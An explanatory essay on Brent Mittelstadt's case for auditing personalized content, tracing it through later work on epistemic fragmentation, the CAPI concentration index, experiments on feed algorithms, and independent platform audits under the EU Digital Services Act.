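# Brent Mittelstadt on auditing algorithms and transparency in personalized content

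## The 2016 argument for auditing personalized content

Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist and philosopher, is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy and Director of Research at the Oxford Internet Institute. His University of Oxford profile, *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, lists AI ethics, algorithmic fairness and technology law among his fields, and the ethical auditing of automated systems among the subjects of his highly cited work.

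Mittelstadt set out a case for auditing in a twelve-page article, *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (2016). He submitted it at the end of August 2016, two months after the Brexit referendum and during the American presidential campaign. The article is about software that selects the posts, search results and adverts each user sees, based on that user's recorded or inferred interests. Ranking algorithms determine which topics count as trending and which items come first. Profiling algorithms infer people's tastes and attributes from small patterns in their behaviour and group them with others who show similar patterns, so a user who has never stated a political view may still receive content the system associates with people like her. Bots, which are automated accounts that post and reply, add particular messages to the supply of content.

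Newspapers also select stories, often with a slant, and *Should there be a better accounting of the algorithms* (Sutcliffe and Mittelstadt, 2016), an interview from December 2016, opens with the question of how a feed differs from a tabloid's editorial boardroom. Mittelstadt answered that readers of The Daily Mail or The Guardian have some idea of the paper's values, and that its editors can at least explain their choices to one another. Users of a feed may not know what values the system has inferred for them, and the platform's staff often cannot explain why some users saw a story and others did not. He also distinguished personalization from state censorship such as China's Great Firewall. Censorship makes material unreachable, while personalization leaves it reachable for anyone who makes the effort to look, though users who do not know they are missing something have little reason to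 do so.

### From open debate to a right to be informed

The premise comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist. According to his theory of communicative action, anyone who makes a statement also claims that it is true, that it is right by the relevant norms, and that they mean it. Listeners may question any of these "validity claims", and the speaker must then give reasons. Participants must take each other seriously and be willing to change position. Mittelstadt infers that political debate depends on transparency, because people who question a claim need access to the evidence, beliefs and values behind it.

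Suppose a voter tells her neighbour that crime in their town is rising, based on the crime stories in her feed. When the neighbour asks how she knows, she can point to the stories. But she has no way of knowing, and so cannot mention, that the software picked them because she lingered over a similar one last month, or that it left out police figures showing a fall in crime. Although she answers in good faith, her neighbour cannot fully question her claim.

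Mittelstadt grants that nobody knows all the sources of their own opinions, but he argues that personalization systems purposefully and systematically limit what people find, and so routinely create new gaps in self-knowledge. He also argues that the software is not neutral, because designers express a preference whenever they choose one design over another, and further biases emerge when people use the software in ways the designers did not foresee.

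He derives a "political right to transparency" from this. Citizens would have a right to know how, and how much, personalization systems influence political actors, but not a right to be free of that influence.

### What an audit can find out

An algorithm audit investigates how an algorithm works or what effects it has. Mittelstadt proposes auditing as one way to supply the information. In a functionality audit, the auditor tries to establish how the algorithm reaches its outputs, such as why it put a given user in a given category, and what it would do with new inputs. Sometimes a list of the features that mattered may be enough. Auditors can also read the source code, but large teams write such code over long periods, and untangling it takes more labour and expertise than most auditors have. Some biases also appear only when the code runs on particular data. In an impact audit, the auditor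 uses the outputs to measure the kinds, severity and spread of the effects, without needing to examine the algorithm's inner workings.

Mittelstadt explains why users cannot audit personalized content themselves by comparing it to a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell that the car will not start, and takes it to a mechanic. A user with a faulty profile sees no such sign, because the feed still fills with items and the user cannot know that better ones existed.

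Mittelstadt takes his methods of impact auditing from *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which adapts a technique that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the version for jobs, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to carry out a similar audit of an online platform. Mittelstadt repeats the weaknesses they identify in one of these, the code audit, and adopts the other four for measuring impact.

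| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users, or collects results that they agree to share | What real people receive in ordinary use | No experiment, so causes stay uncertain; needs a varied sample; self-reports are unreliable |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated queries and records the answers | Patterns in publicly available content | No random assignment; may breach terms of service and US computer-crime law |
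| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Whether a change in one trait changes the output | Deception; legal risk; false data might disturb the system under study |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people, paid or unpaid, as testers | Much the same as sock puppets, with less legal risk | Cost; false data again, if testers play a part |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising because of how they read American law in 2014. Under that reading, researchers could hire people to do what a computer program would do, but could not use a program that posed as a person, a distinction Sandvig and colleagues found absurd.

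None of the four designs can explain what it finds. In one of Mittelstadt's examples, customers who compare time-stamped prices for one product on Amazon can show that prices vary from person to person, but not why, or why only certain groups are affected. This limit is important for the right he describes, because impact audits address the extent of the influence but not its methods. Examining the methods requires a functionality audit, which is much harder to carry out.

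### The items nobody saw

Even the extent of bias in a feed can't be measured without some knowledge of what else the platform could have shown. For example, a user's feed might hold 50 political items, 40 of them (80%) left-wing. If half of the available political items were left-wing, a selection blind to politics would have given her about 25, so her feed has a skew of 15 items, or 30 percentage points. If 80% of the available items were left-wing, a blind selection would have given her about 40, so the same feed has no skew. Mittelstadt therefore holds that an audit should ideally include the content that users did not see.

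The arithmetic also requires a political label for every item in the pool, not just the 50 in the feed. A second coder might judge ten of the 40 left-wing items to be neutral reporting. The feed's left-wing share would then drop to 60%, and whether any skew remained would depend on how that coder labelled the rest of the pool. Mittelstadt therefore called for methods of assigning political labels routinely and consistently, and thought this was perhaps the most pressing task for future work. He did not propose a labelling scheme.

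He also left open what belongs in the pool. The invented feed may look heavily skewed compared with everything on the platform, but not compared with posts from the accounts the user chose to follow. If it doesn't, much of the slant comes from her own choices. An auditor has to choose between these comparisons before counting anything, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds the feed heavily skewed.

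### Secrecy, complexity and learned rules

Much of the article concerns obstacles, most of them forms of opacity. An algorithm is opaque when the people it affects cannot tell how or why it produced a result. Mittelstadt draws here on Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy, the specialist skill needed to read code, and the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning.

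Firms keep their algorithms secret for competitive advantage, but there are better reasons for some secrecy. Mittelstadt concedes that a right to transparency might undermine users' privacy and providers' autonomy. Sandvig and colleagues point out that published code helps spammers. The discussion site Reddit published its code but withheld the part that protects its voting system from manipulation. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one part of Reddit's ranking algorithm did, even when they could read the code.

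Machine learning makes auditing harder because no human writes the rules. Programmers set up a procedure that derives them from examples. Mittelstadt illustrates this with a neural network that learns to name a dog's breed from labelled pictures. The network may classify dogs well using features that no breeder would mention, and its operators can run it without knowing what those features are. Some training methods involve random steps and give similar but not identical results from the same data, so an auditor who trains a copy cannot be sure that it uses the same rules as the original. Some errors are also normal in such systems, so a single odd recommendation proves little.

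Mittelstadt replies that people too readily mistake a lack of access, expertise or reporting for overwhelming complexity, and that believing algorithms are incomprehensible is no excuse for giving up on good political debate. This seems right about access and reporting, since a law can order both and an impact audit does not require anyone to understand the learned rules. His reply is weaker on the rules themselves. He writes that the logic of some decisions may be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans, and that an auditor who observes the effects may still gain no usable insight into how the system works. So by his account, citizens could learn the extent of the influence well before anyone could explain the methods to them, although the right he defined covers both.

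### Who is to audit

Mittelstadt presents auditing as an ethical duty of the companies that run the systems, but says it is infeasible unless they cooperate or regulators strongly compel them. He raises the possibility of a public regulator doing this work only in the conclusion, where he suggests it could look for biased outcomes in how types of content are distributed across political groups. The regulator or another trusted third party could also require companies to describe how their algorithms work, how effective they are and what errors they tend to make, without revealing proprietary designs.

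The model for this regulator is Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, which Mittelstadt cites in its 2016 version. Tutt expected criminal and tort law to fail against the harms of complex algorithms, and proposed an American agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration that would keep certain new algorithms off the market until it approved them. Mittelstadt mostly borrows the milder parts, classification and disclosure, though he mentions that a regulator could ban or severely restrict some types of machine learning in personalization. The comparison with drug approval is still disputed. The AI Now Institute (2024) treats the FDA as a source of lessons for AI policy rather than a road map, while R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposes the licensing approach.

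In the December interview, Sutcliffe and Mittelstadt say more specifically that companies would audit internally and a government agency or researchers would audit externally. European law now requires external audits of the largest platforms. In 2016 Mittelstadt suggested only that companies could start by cooperating more with researchers.

This is hard to reconcile with the methods he adopted, which Sandvig and colleagues designed for unwilling platforms. They expected companies to organize against audits, especially companies that had done wrong, and deliberately left out any design in which researchers ask the platform about its own conduct. A company that audits itself does not need fake accounts or hired testers. It can also find out far more easily which items its software passed over, evidence that outsiders lack. But the public then has to take the company's word for the result,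 and the 2016 article's only safeguard against a dishonest report is the possible regulator.

### Does the argument hold?

The argument is weakest in the step from Habermas to a legal right. Habermas's conditions apply to people who argue with one another, which a search engine does not do. Mittelstadt therefore needs a further premise, that whoever systematically shapes what those people know owes them an account of it. That premise seems reasonable, but it does not follow from the theory of validity claims.

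Habermas connected his ethics to law. His discourse principle holds that norms can be valid if everyone taking part in a practical discourse approves of them. In a passage of *Between Facts and Norms* (1996) that appears on Contemporary Thinkers' page *Jürgen Habermas*, he derives from it each person's right to the greatest possible equal liberties. For platforms, the principle provides a test that a transparency law would have to pass, but not the law itself. The firms and the users whose privacy is at stake are among those who must be able to agree to such a law. Mittelstadt is suitably cautious in writing that citizens "may require" the right, and his discussion of auditing begins by assuming that they have it. He looked to the European Union's forthcoming data protection law for legal force, and expected it to require explanations of automated decisions.

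Mittelstadt cites the US Federal Communications Commission's former fairness doctrine and the BBC's fairness principle as precedents. Both sets of broadcasting rules promote balance in political content, but they apply only partly to platforms. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, so any viewer can judge its balance, whereas a platform could show equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing material overall while each user saw only one side. The rules also require more than Mittelstadt does, because they govern the content itself, while the right he proposes covers only information about how it is selected. He leaves open whether platforms should meet a similar standard.

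Sandvig and colleagues describe a closer precedent, though they use it for another purpose. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system through which travel agents booked flights on many airlines, and arranged the displays to favour its own flights. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of such systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications. This requirement was very nearly a right to know the methods. But it was easier to comply with for a ranking with explicit criteria than it would be for a feed that runs on learned rules.

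In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing into a system is not the same as understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little when the people who receive it have no power to act. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* (2018) that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Mittelstadt had made a related point in the interview with Sutcliffe, saying that opening algorithms to scrutiny would not solve the problem by itself and that the information must be meaningful to users to accomplish anything. He wanted platforms to show people their blind spots and where they lie on the system's map of values, and to volunteer some idea of how the system has classified them.

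Such notices would help users understand their feeds but would do less to give them power over what they see. The hypothetical user who learns that her feed leans 30 points further left than the pool can look for news elsewhere, but she cannot change the ranking. A regulator with the authority to demand changes could do more with the information, though it would need a more technical account.

In the review *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023), also a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, credits Mittelstadt with the distinction between functionality, code and impact audits and calls them complementary. The review's main division, however, is between audits that test a system's outputs and audits that examine how a company develops and manages its systems, which the 2016 article discusses only briefly. Mökander's definition of auditing also requires the auditor to be operationally independent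 of the party being audited and to have a predefined baseline to judge against. Personalized political content had no such baseline in 2016, as Mittelstadt acknowledged in calling for standard labels.

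## Measuring what personalization shows and hides, from 2021

In 2021, Mittelstadt returned to the problem of unseen items with the philosopher Silvia Milano, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Chris Russell, then at Amazon. They wrote about online adverts, where regulators already had rules but could no longer easily tell when advertisers broke them.

### Why nobody complains

Advertising regulators have long relied on complaints. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* that the person who complains is usually not the person at risk. For example, a financial adviser might recognize a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might worry that a fashion advert preys on teenagers' insecurity about their bodies. They can object on other people's behalf because every reader of a printed newspaper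 sees the same adverts. Online, the adviser may never see the adverts aimed at people in debt, or the teacher those aimed at teenagers.

Milano and colleagues use the term "personal context" for the facts about a person together with the content that person receives. They call it "epistemic fragmentation" when nobody can see anyone else's personal context. This differs from a filter bubble, in which a user sees too narrow a range of views. Someone could receive a wide variety of adverts and still not know what her neighbours receive.

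Some adverts, such as those that make false claims, are harmful whoever sees them. Others are harmful only because of who does or does not receive them. A gambling advert may exploit people in a deprived area, and an ordinary job advert becomes discriminatory if it never reaches one group. People in that group are unlikely to notice that they missed the advert, as with gaps in a personalized feed.

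Platforms tell users why they received an advert, but these explanations don't show what other people received. If an advert with a sexist stereotype goes only to people who agree with the stereotype, they are unlikely to object, however good the explanation is. Regulators can investigate for themselves. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has used avatars that pose as children, much like the sock puppets Sandvig and colleagues described. But a regulator must know in advance which groups to imitate. To find out what a group is missing, it would need a record of the platform's adverts sorted by audience, which raises privacy concerns.

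Milano and colleagues therefore propose a "civic model", in which people can see parts of one another's personal contexts and help to monitor the system. They suggest four ways to move towards it:

- Regulators could allow targeting only by broad categories, or require some random noise so that people outside the target group also see an advert.
- They could set quotas for targeted adverts, either per user or per advert.
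- They could ban targeting.
- Researchers and others could build tools that recreate a shared view. The Markup, a news organization, planned to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

They concede that none of these would be enough alone. Noise might show the teacher an advert aimed at teenagers, but she would not know who it was aimed at unless the platform told her. A ban on targeted adverts would not restore a shared context if the rest of the page is personalized. Only the recording tools directly address the lack of information about other people, and they depend on the platform allowing them or a law forcing it to.

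### Treating each consumer as a market

A regulator with such records would still need a way to summarize them. Laux, Stephany and colleagues (2022), in *The Concentration-after-Personalisation Index (CAPI)*, proposed one, with Wachter, Russell and Mittelstadt among the co-authors. They adapted the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares:

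HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²

Four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% give 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. A monopoly gives 1, and many small firms of similar size give a number close to 0.

The CAPI uses shares of adverts instead of sales, and it treats each consumer as a separate market. For each consumer, the auditor works out what share of the adverts she saw came from each seller, squares the shares and adds them. The CAPI is the average of these scores over all *n* consumers:

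CAPI = (HHI₁ + HHI₂ + … + HHIₙ) / n

Suppose ten sellers each place a tenth of all adverts. The market index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which looks healthy. But suppose there are 1,000 consumers, and each seller reaches a different 100 of them. Every consumer then has one share of 1 and nine shares of 0, so her score is 1, and so is the average. If everyone saw all ten sellers equally, the CAPI would be 0.10, the same as the market index. (The formula as printed also divides each consumer's score by *n*. This must be a slip, since it would make the CAPI in the first case 0.001, and the paper's own examples come out right only without it.)

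When everyone sees the same number of adverts, the CAPI always lies between the market index and 1. The gap between the two indices shows how much concentration the market index hides.

### The mattress market

Laux and colleagues had no real records of who saw which ads, so they invented a mattress market with 1,000 consumers in ten groups of 100. A seller called Dreamy advertises to a random half of the consumers. MyMattress then enters and targets five of the groups. Finally, SleepTight targets one group.

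| Sellers | Market HHI | CAPI | Variance of consumers' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Dreamy and MyMattress | 0.500 | 0.829 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.422 | 0.786 | 0.069 |

The second row shows why the index is useful. Two sellers split the market evenly, but about two thirds of the consumers who see any advert see adverts from only one seller.

The variance in the third row is higher because the consumers SleepTight targets have unusually low scores, which means they have the widest choice in the market. MyMattress targets the same group, so everyone in it sees at least two sellers and about half see all three, which gives scores of 0.50 or 0.33. Laux and colleagues take the higher variance as a sign that SleepTight has trapped the group in a "targeting pocket", where consumers hear from one seller although the market is competitive, but their own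 set-up contradicts this. Variance does not distinguish low outliers from high ones, so an auditor would have to look at the individual scores before concluding that anyone was trapped.

About 250 consumers in this market see no mattress adverts. The formula cannot score them, because calculating their shares would require dividing by zero, and the published averages match a calculation that leaves them out. So the index misses people whom an advertiser excludes completely, and such exclusion was one of the harms that worried Milano and colleagues.

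### Adding random adverts

The proposed remedy develops the 2021 idea of noise. A platform would send some of each seller's adverts to random consumers. Laux and Stephany (2022), in *A Smart Tool for Fairer Online Advertising*, compare this to flipping a coin over who receives them. Adding noise reduces the number of clicks advertisers get, so the platform has to decide how much to add. In the simulation, a quarter of untargeted consumers click on an advert, while half of MyMattress's target group and all of SleepTight's do. With 40% noise, the variance between groups fell by 96%, MyMattress lost 14% of its clicks and SleepTight lost 29%. Laux and colleagues call this the optimal level because more noise would barely reduce the variance further, and they suggest that a court might find the balance proportionate under EU law.

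The figure of 40% applies only to this invented market. They acknowledge that real click rates are probably below 1%. In this market, noise also does little to increase the average consumer's choice. If all three sellers advertised entirely at random, the CAPI would be about 0.80, slightly higher than with targeting. Noise makes the groups more alike, but most people still see one seller or none.

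Noise would help much more in the ten-seller example. If 40% of the adverts became random, a consumer who saw a large number of them would get 64% from her usual seller and 4% from each of the other nine. Her score would drop from 1 to about 0.42. Noise is therefore a good remedy for the extreme case that motivated the index, but a regulator would need to check that the case exists before requiring it.

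The CAPI does not measure political slant. A feed divided equally among ten left-wing outlets would score 0.10, the same as one divided equally among ten outlets from across the political spectrum. An auditor could count political categories instead of sellers, but would then need the political labels that Mittelstadt asked for in 2016. The index also requires a record of what each individual saw. Total views for each advert would give only the market-wide figure.

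### What feed algorithms show people

In the 2016 article, Mittelstadt assumed that personalization can harm political debate. He was more cautious that December, when Sutcliffe asked him in an interview whether it was a real problem for democracy. He replied that it was difficult to say, partly because the data were hard to get. He thought proving overall harm to democracy was "quite another" matter from showing that users receive a narrow range of content.

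Researchers have since learned a good deal about the content. Several compare a platform's ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The chronological feed is a workable substitute for the missing pool of unseen items.

Milli and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked readers to place each tweet on a scale from far left to far right and measured partisanship as the distance from the centre. Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified both partisan tweets and tweets hostile to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations.

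Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured whether the ranked feed on X (formerly Twitter) favoured conservative or liberal posts. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some also installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both feeds. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model, to label posts as conservative or liberal and to identify activists and news outlets, and they checked its labels against human judgements. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, a relative increase of about 20%. Liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, an increase of about 3%, while posts from news organizations were 15.5 points less common, a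 drop of more than half.

These results do not apply to every platform or every accusation of bias. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tests the belief that TikTok quietly suppresses one side of contested issues. It uses a classifier to label posts on three political topics and finds no evidence of moderate or large suppression, though smaller effects remain possible. Oppositional content attracted more engagement.

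Automatic labelling partly meets Mittelstadt's call for routine political labels, but there is still no common standard. On X, about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected counted as political, compared with 32% in a 2024 experiment that used a broad definition from the Pew Research Center. The studies' dates and samples also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the labels.

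### What people believe afterwards

Effects on opinions are smaller and less consistent. Academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and published the main results in 2023. Switching users to a chronological feed changed how much political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Another of the experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), substantially reduced what users saw from like-minded sources. The researchers classified the friends, pages and groups that posts came from, rather than the posts themselves. Most of what users saw came from like-minded sources, but seeing less of it did not make them less polarized.

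Gauthier and colleagues found evidence on X that feed algorithms can nonetheless affect political attitudes. There, too, switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on users' attitudes. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

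Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off therefore does not undo its earlier influence. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

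If the explanation is right, it also complicates the choice of baseline for an audit, because posts from followed accounts may not reflect only a user's own choices. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. An auditor who used those feeds as the neutral comparison would miss part of the algorithm's effect.

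Other researchers have imposed their own rankings on people's feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in November 2025, reports two experiments with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week. A language model picked out political posts using the Pew definition and checked each for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four signs down the feed in one experiment and added more such posts in the other.

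Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues found that reducing hostile posts raised the average rating by 2.11 degrees compared with a control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Increasing hostile posts lowered the rating by 2.48 degrees. They estimate that these changes are about as large as three years of the long-term growth in American polarization, but the experiment lasted a week, so it cannot show whether the changes last.

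Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigning 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. The rankings used language models to identify constructive or bridge-building content. One replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. They could change only desktop feeds, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking everywhere.

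These two experiments show that the order of posts can alter people's feelings about their opponents, at least slightly. They do not show that personalization caused the hostility, and none of the experiments measured Mittelstadt's main concern, whether people can give and question reasons in a debate. How little users notice may be more relevant to that concern. At the end of the X experiment, 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, told Piccardi and colleagues that they had noticed no difference from the extension. Others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made.

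## Independent audits of platforms in European law, from 2021

In 2016, Mittelstadt suggested that a public regulator might check personalized content for bias. The European Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law on online services, instead required the largest platforms to hire auditors for yearly checks. In *Taming the Few*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) found two faults in the draft, both caused by its focus on size.

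The strictest rules apply only to a "very large online platform", one with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Harms on smaller platforms could therefore go unnoticed. In an interview, *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (Laux and Sutcliffe, 2022), Laux says that a platform with 20 million users could host a misinformation campaign aimed at a receptive group of voters. He accepts that screening for such risks is expensive and that it makes sense to spend the money where the most people are exposed. He also sees some protectionism in the threshold, since European platforms tend to be smaller than American ones.

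The final law kept the threshold of 45 million users. In August 2026 the Commission added the games platform Roblox to the list, with 46.6 million users. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that companies supply such figures themselves. The Commission can also remove a service from the list, as it did with the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025, and Stripchat's extra duties ended four months later. Smaller platforms don't need a yearly audit, but they still have some duties, which national authorities enforce, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*.

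### How a platform could capture its auditor

The second fault is the risk of "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the platforms that hire them and control their access to data. There are only a few very large platforms, while many firms, non-profits and university researchers might want to audit them. The platforms can therefore choose auditors who are likely to "play ball", as Laux puts it. Auditors who please their first client get hired again, and over time a few could dominate the market.

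Auditors also need the platform's data to do their work. Exclusive access to data can make an academic's career, which is a reason to stay on good terms with the company. For an auditor with data science skills, the best-paid jobs are probably in the industry she audits. These incentives don't depend on bribery or bad faith, and Laux thinks they could influence auditors who start with "the best critical intentions".

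His main comparison is with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Three agencies held over 90% of the market and gave inflated ratings to subprime mortgages to increase their revenue. They also "herded", meaning that each took its rivals' ratings into account when setting its own. The comparison seems apt for incentives, but platforms may be the harder case because a bad audit might never come to light. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, but Laux points out that misinformation has no equivalent of a stock index that drops 50% in a few days.

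### Which safeguards became law

Laux and his co-authors looked for remedies in the reform of financial auditing after the crisis. The table compares four of these remedies with Article 37 of the DSA, which requires the audits, and with the delegated regulation, which contains the Commission's more detailed rules for conducting them. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* summarizes the independence rules, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) goes through the delegated regulation.

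| Safeguard | Model that Laux describes | Rule for DSA audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | EU law makes certain auditors rotate after seven years with a client | Adopted in a weaker form: the limit is ten consecutive years |
| Waiting period before changing sides | Two years before an auditor may take a key management post at a client | Partly adopted: no related non-audit services for a year before and after the audit, but no similar bar on taking a job |
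| Joint audits | French companies must appoint two firms that work together | Not adopted: one firm is enough, though it may subcontract specialist work |
| Appointment by the regulator | An idea for reform | Not adopted: the platform chooses and pays |

The law also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, and the delegated regulation requires auditors to attach their contract with the platform to the report. These protections are useful, but the law still lets the platform choose its auditor, which was the first step in the account of capture. The rotation rule won't force any platform to change auditors until about 2034, because the first audits took place in 2024.

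It is also unclear how much the full set of reforms would have achieved. ECMI, a capital markets research institute, describes a March 2024 Commission analysis of the audits of banks, listed companies and similar bodies. Fewer firms do these audits than before the EU reformed them, and the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) still dominate.

### Three rounds of audits

For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must then explain why and propose alternatives.

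The first reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that almost all of them included negative conclusions, with Wikipedia as an exception. Few of these conclusions concerned the most important duties, in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found mostly positive opinions on these two articles, with negative ones only for X.

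EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, had carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The improvements they recommended tended to be clearer policies and more paperwork.

The auditors gave no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body that all three firms belong to. The stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. At Facebook, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal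 justification for these gaps and points out that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. He seems right that a pending investigation is a reason to examine a platform more closely. Following shared guidance is also somewhat like the herding of the rating agencies, since a firm that does so avoids the risk of being alone in its judgment.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow the guidance. It found that X had failed to properly assess how its recommender systems, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but it never produced that document. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X counted this only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI thought X should have considered whether the policy also created risks.

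X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertainty of the law. For the second round of reports, published in late 2025, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

Albert asks whether the DSA has "already fallen victim to audit capture". X was free to change auditors, and its motives can only be inferred. Still, dismissing a critical auditor and hiring one with a known policy of silence is very close to what Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt feared. Rotation would not have prevented this and might even have given X a respectable excuse. Only appointment by the regulator would have taken the choice of auditor away from X.

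The 2026 round provides some evidence on the other side, because it shows that an auditor can repeatedly find the company that hired it non-compliant. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished on 1 December. ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine in August, has until the end of the year to comply with similar duties.

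### What the auditors said about recommender systems

The DSA uses the term "recommender system" for software that selects or ranks what users see, which covers most content personalization systems. Auditors have far better access to these systems than the researchers who studied feeds from outside. The law entitles auditors to all relevant data, and the delegated regulation mentions access to testing environments, staff and premises.

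Auditors have said little about how the platforms' algorithms behave. In its YouTube report, EY gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since the possibility of bias is the reason to test the system. EY did check that YouTube's code and documents matched the main ranking criteria that YouTube publishes. That check is useful, but it doesn't show how the criteria affect people's feeds.

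Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors in the first round checked the controls that platforms must give users over their recommendations:

- At YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. It did not say how large.
- At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the option easily. The two reports are nearly identical.
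- At TikTok, KPMG could not establish that the options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

KPMG's answer was the most candid. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones on similar or weaker evidence. The number of negative findings is therefore a poor guide to which platform behaves best.

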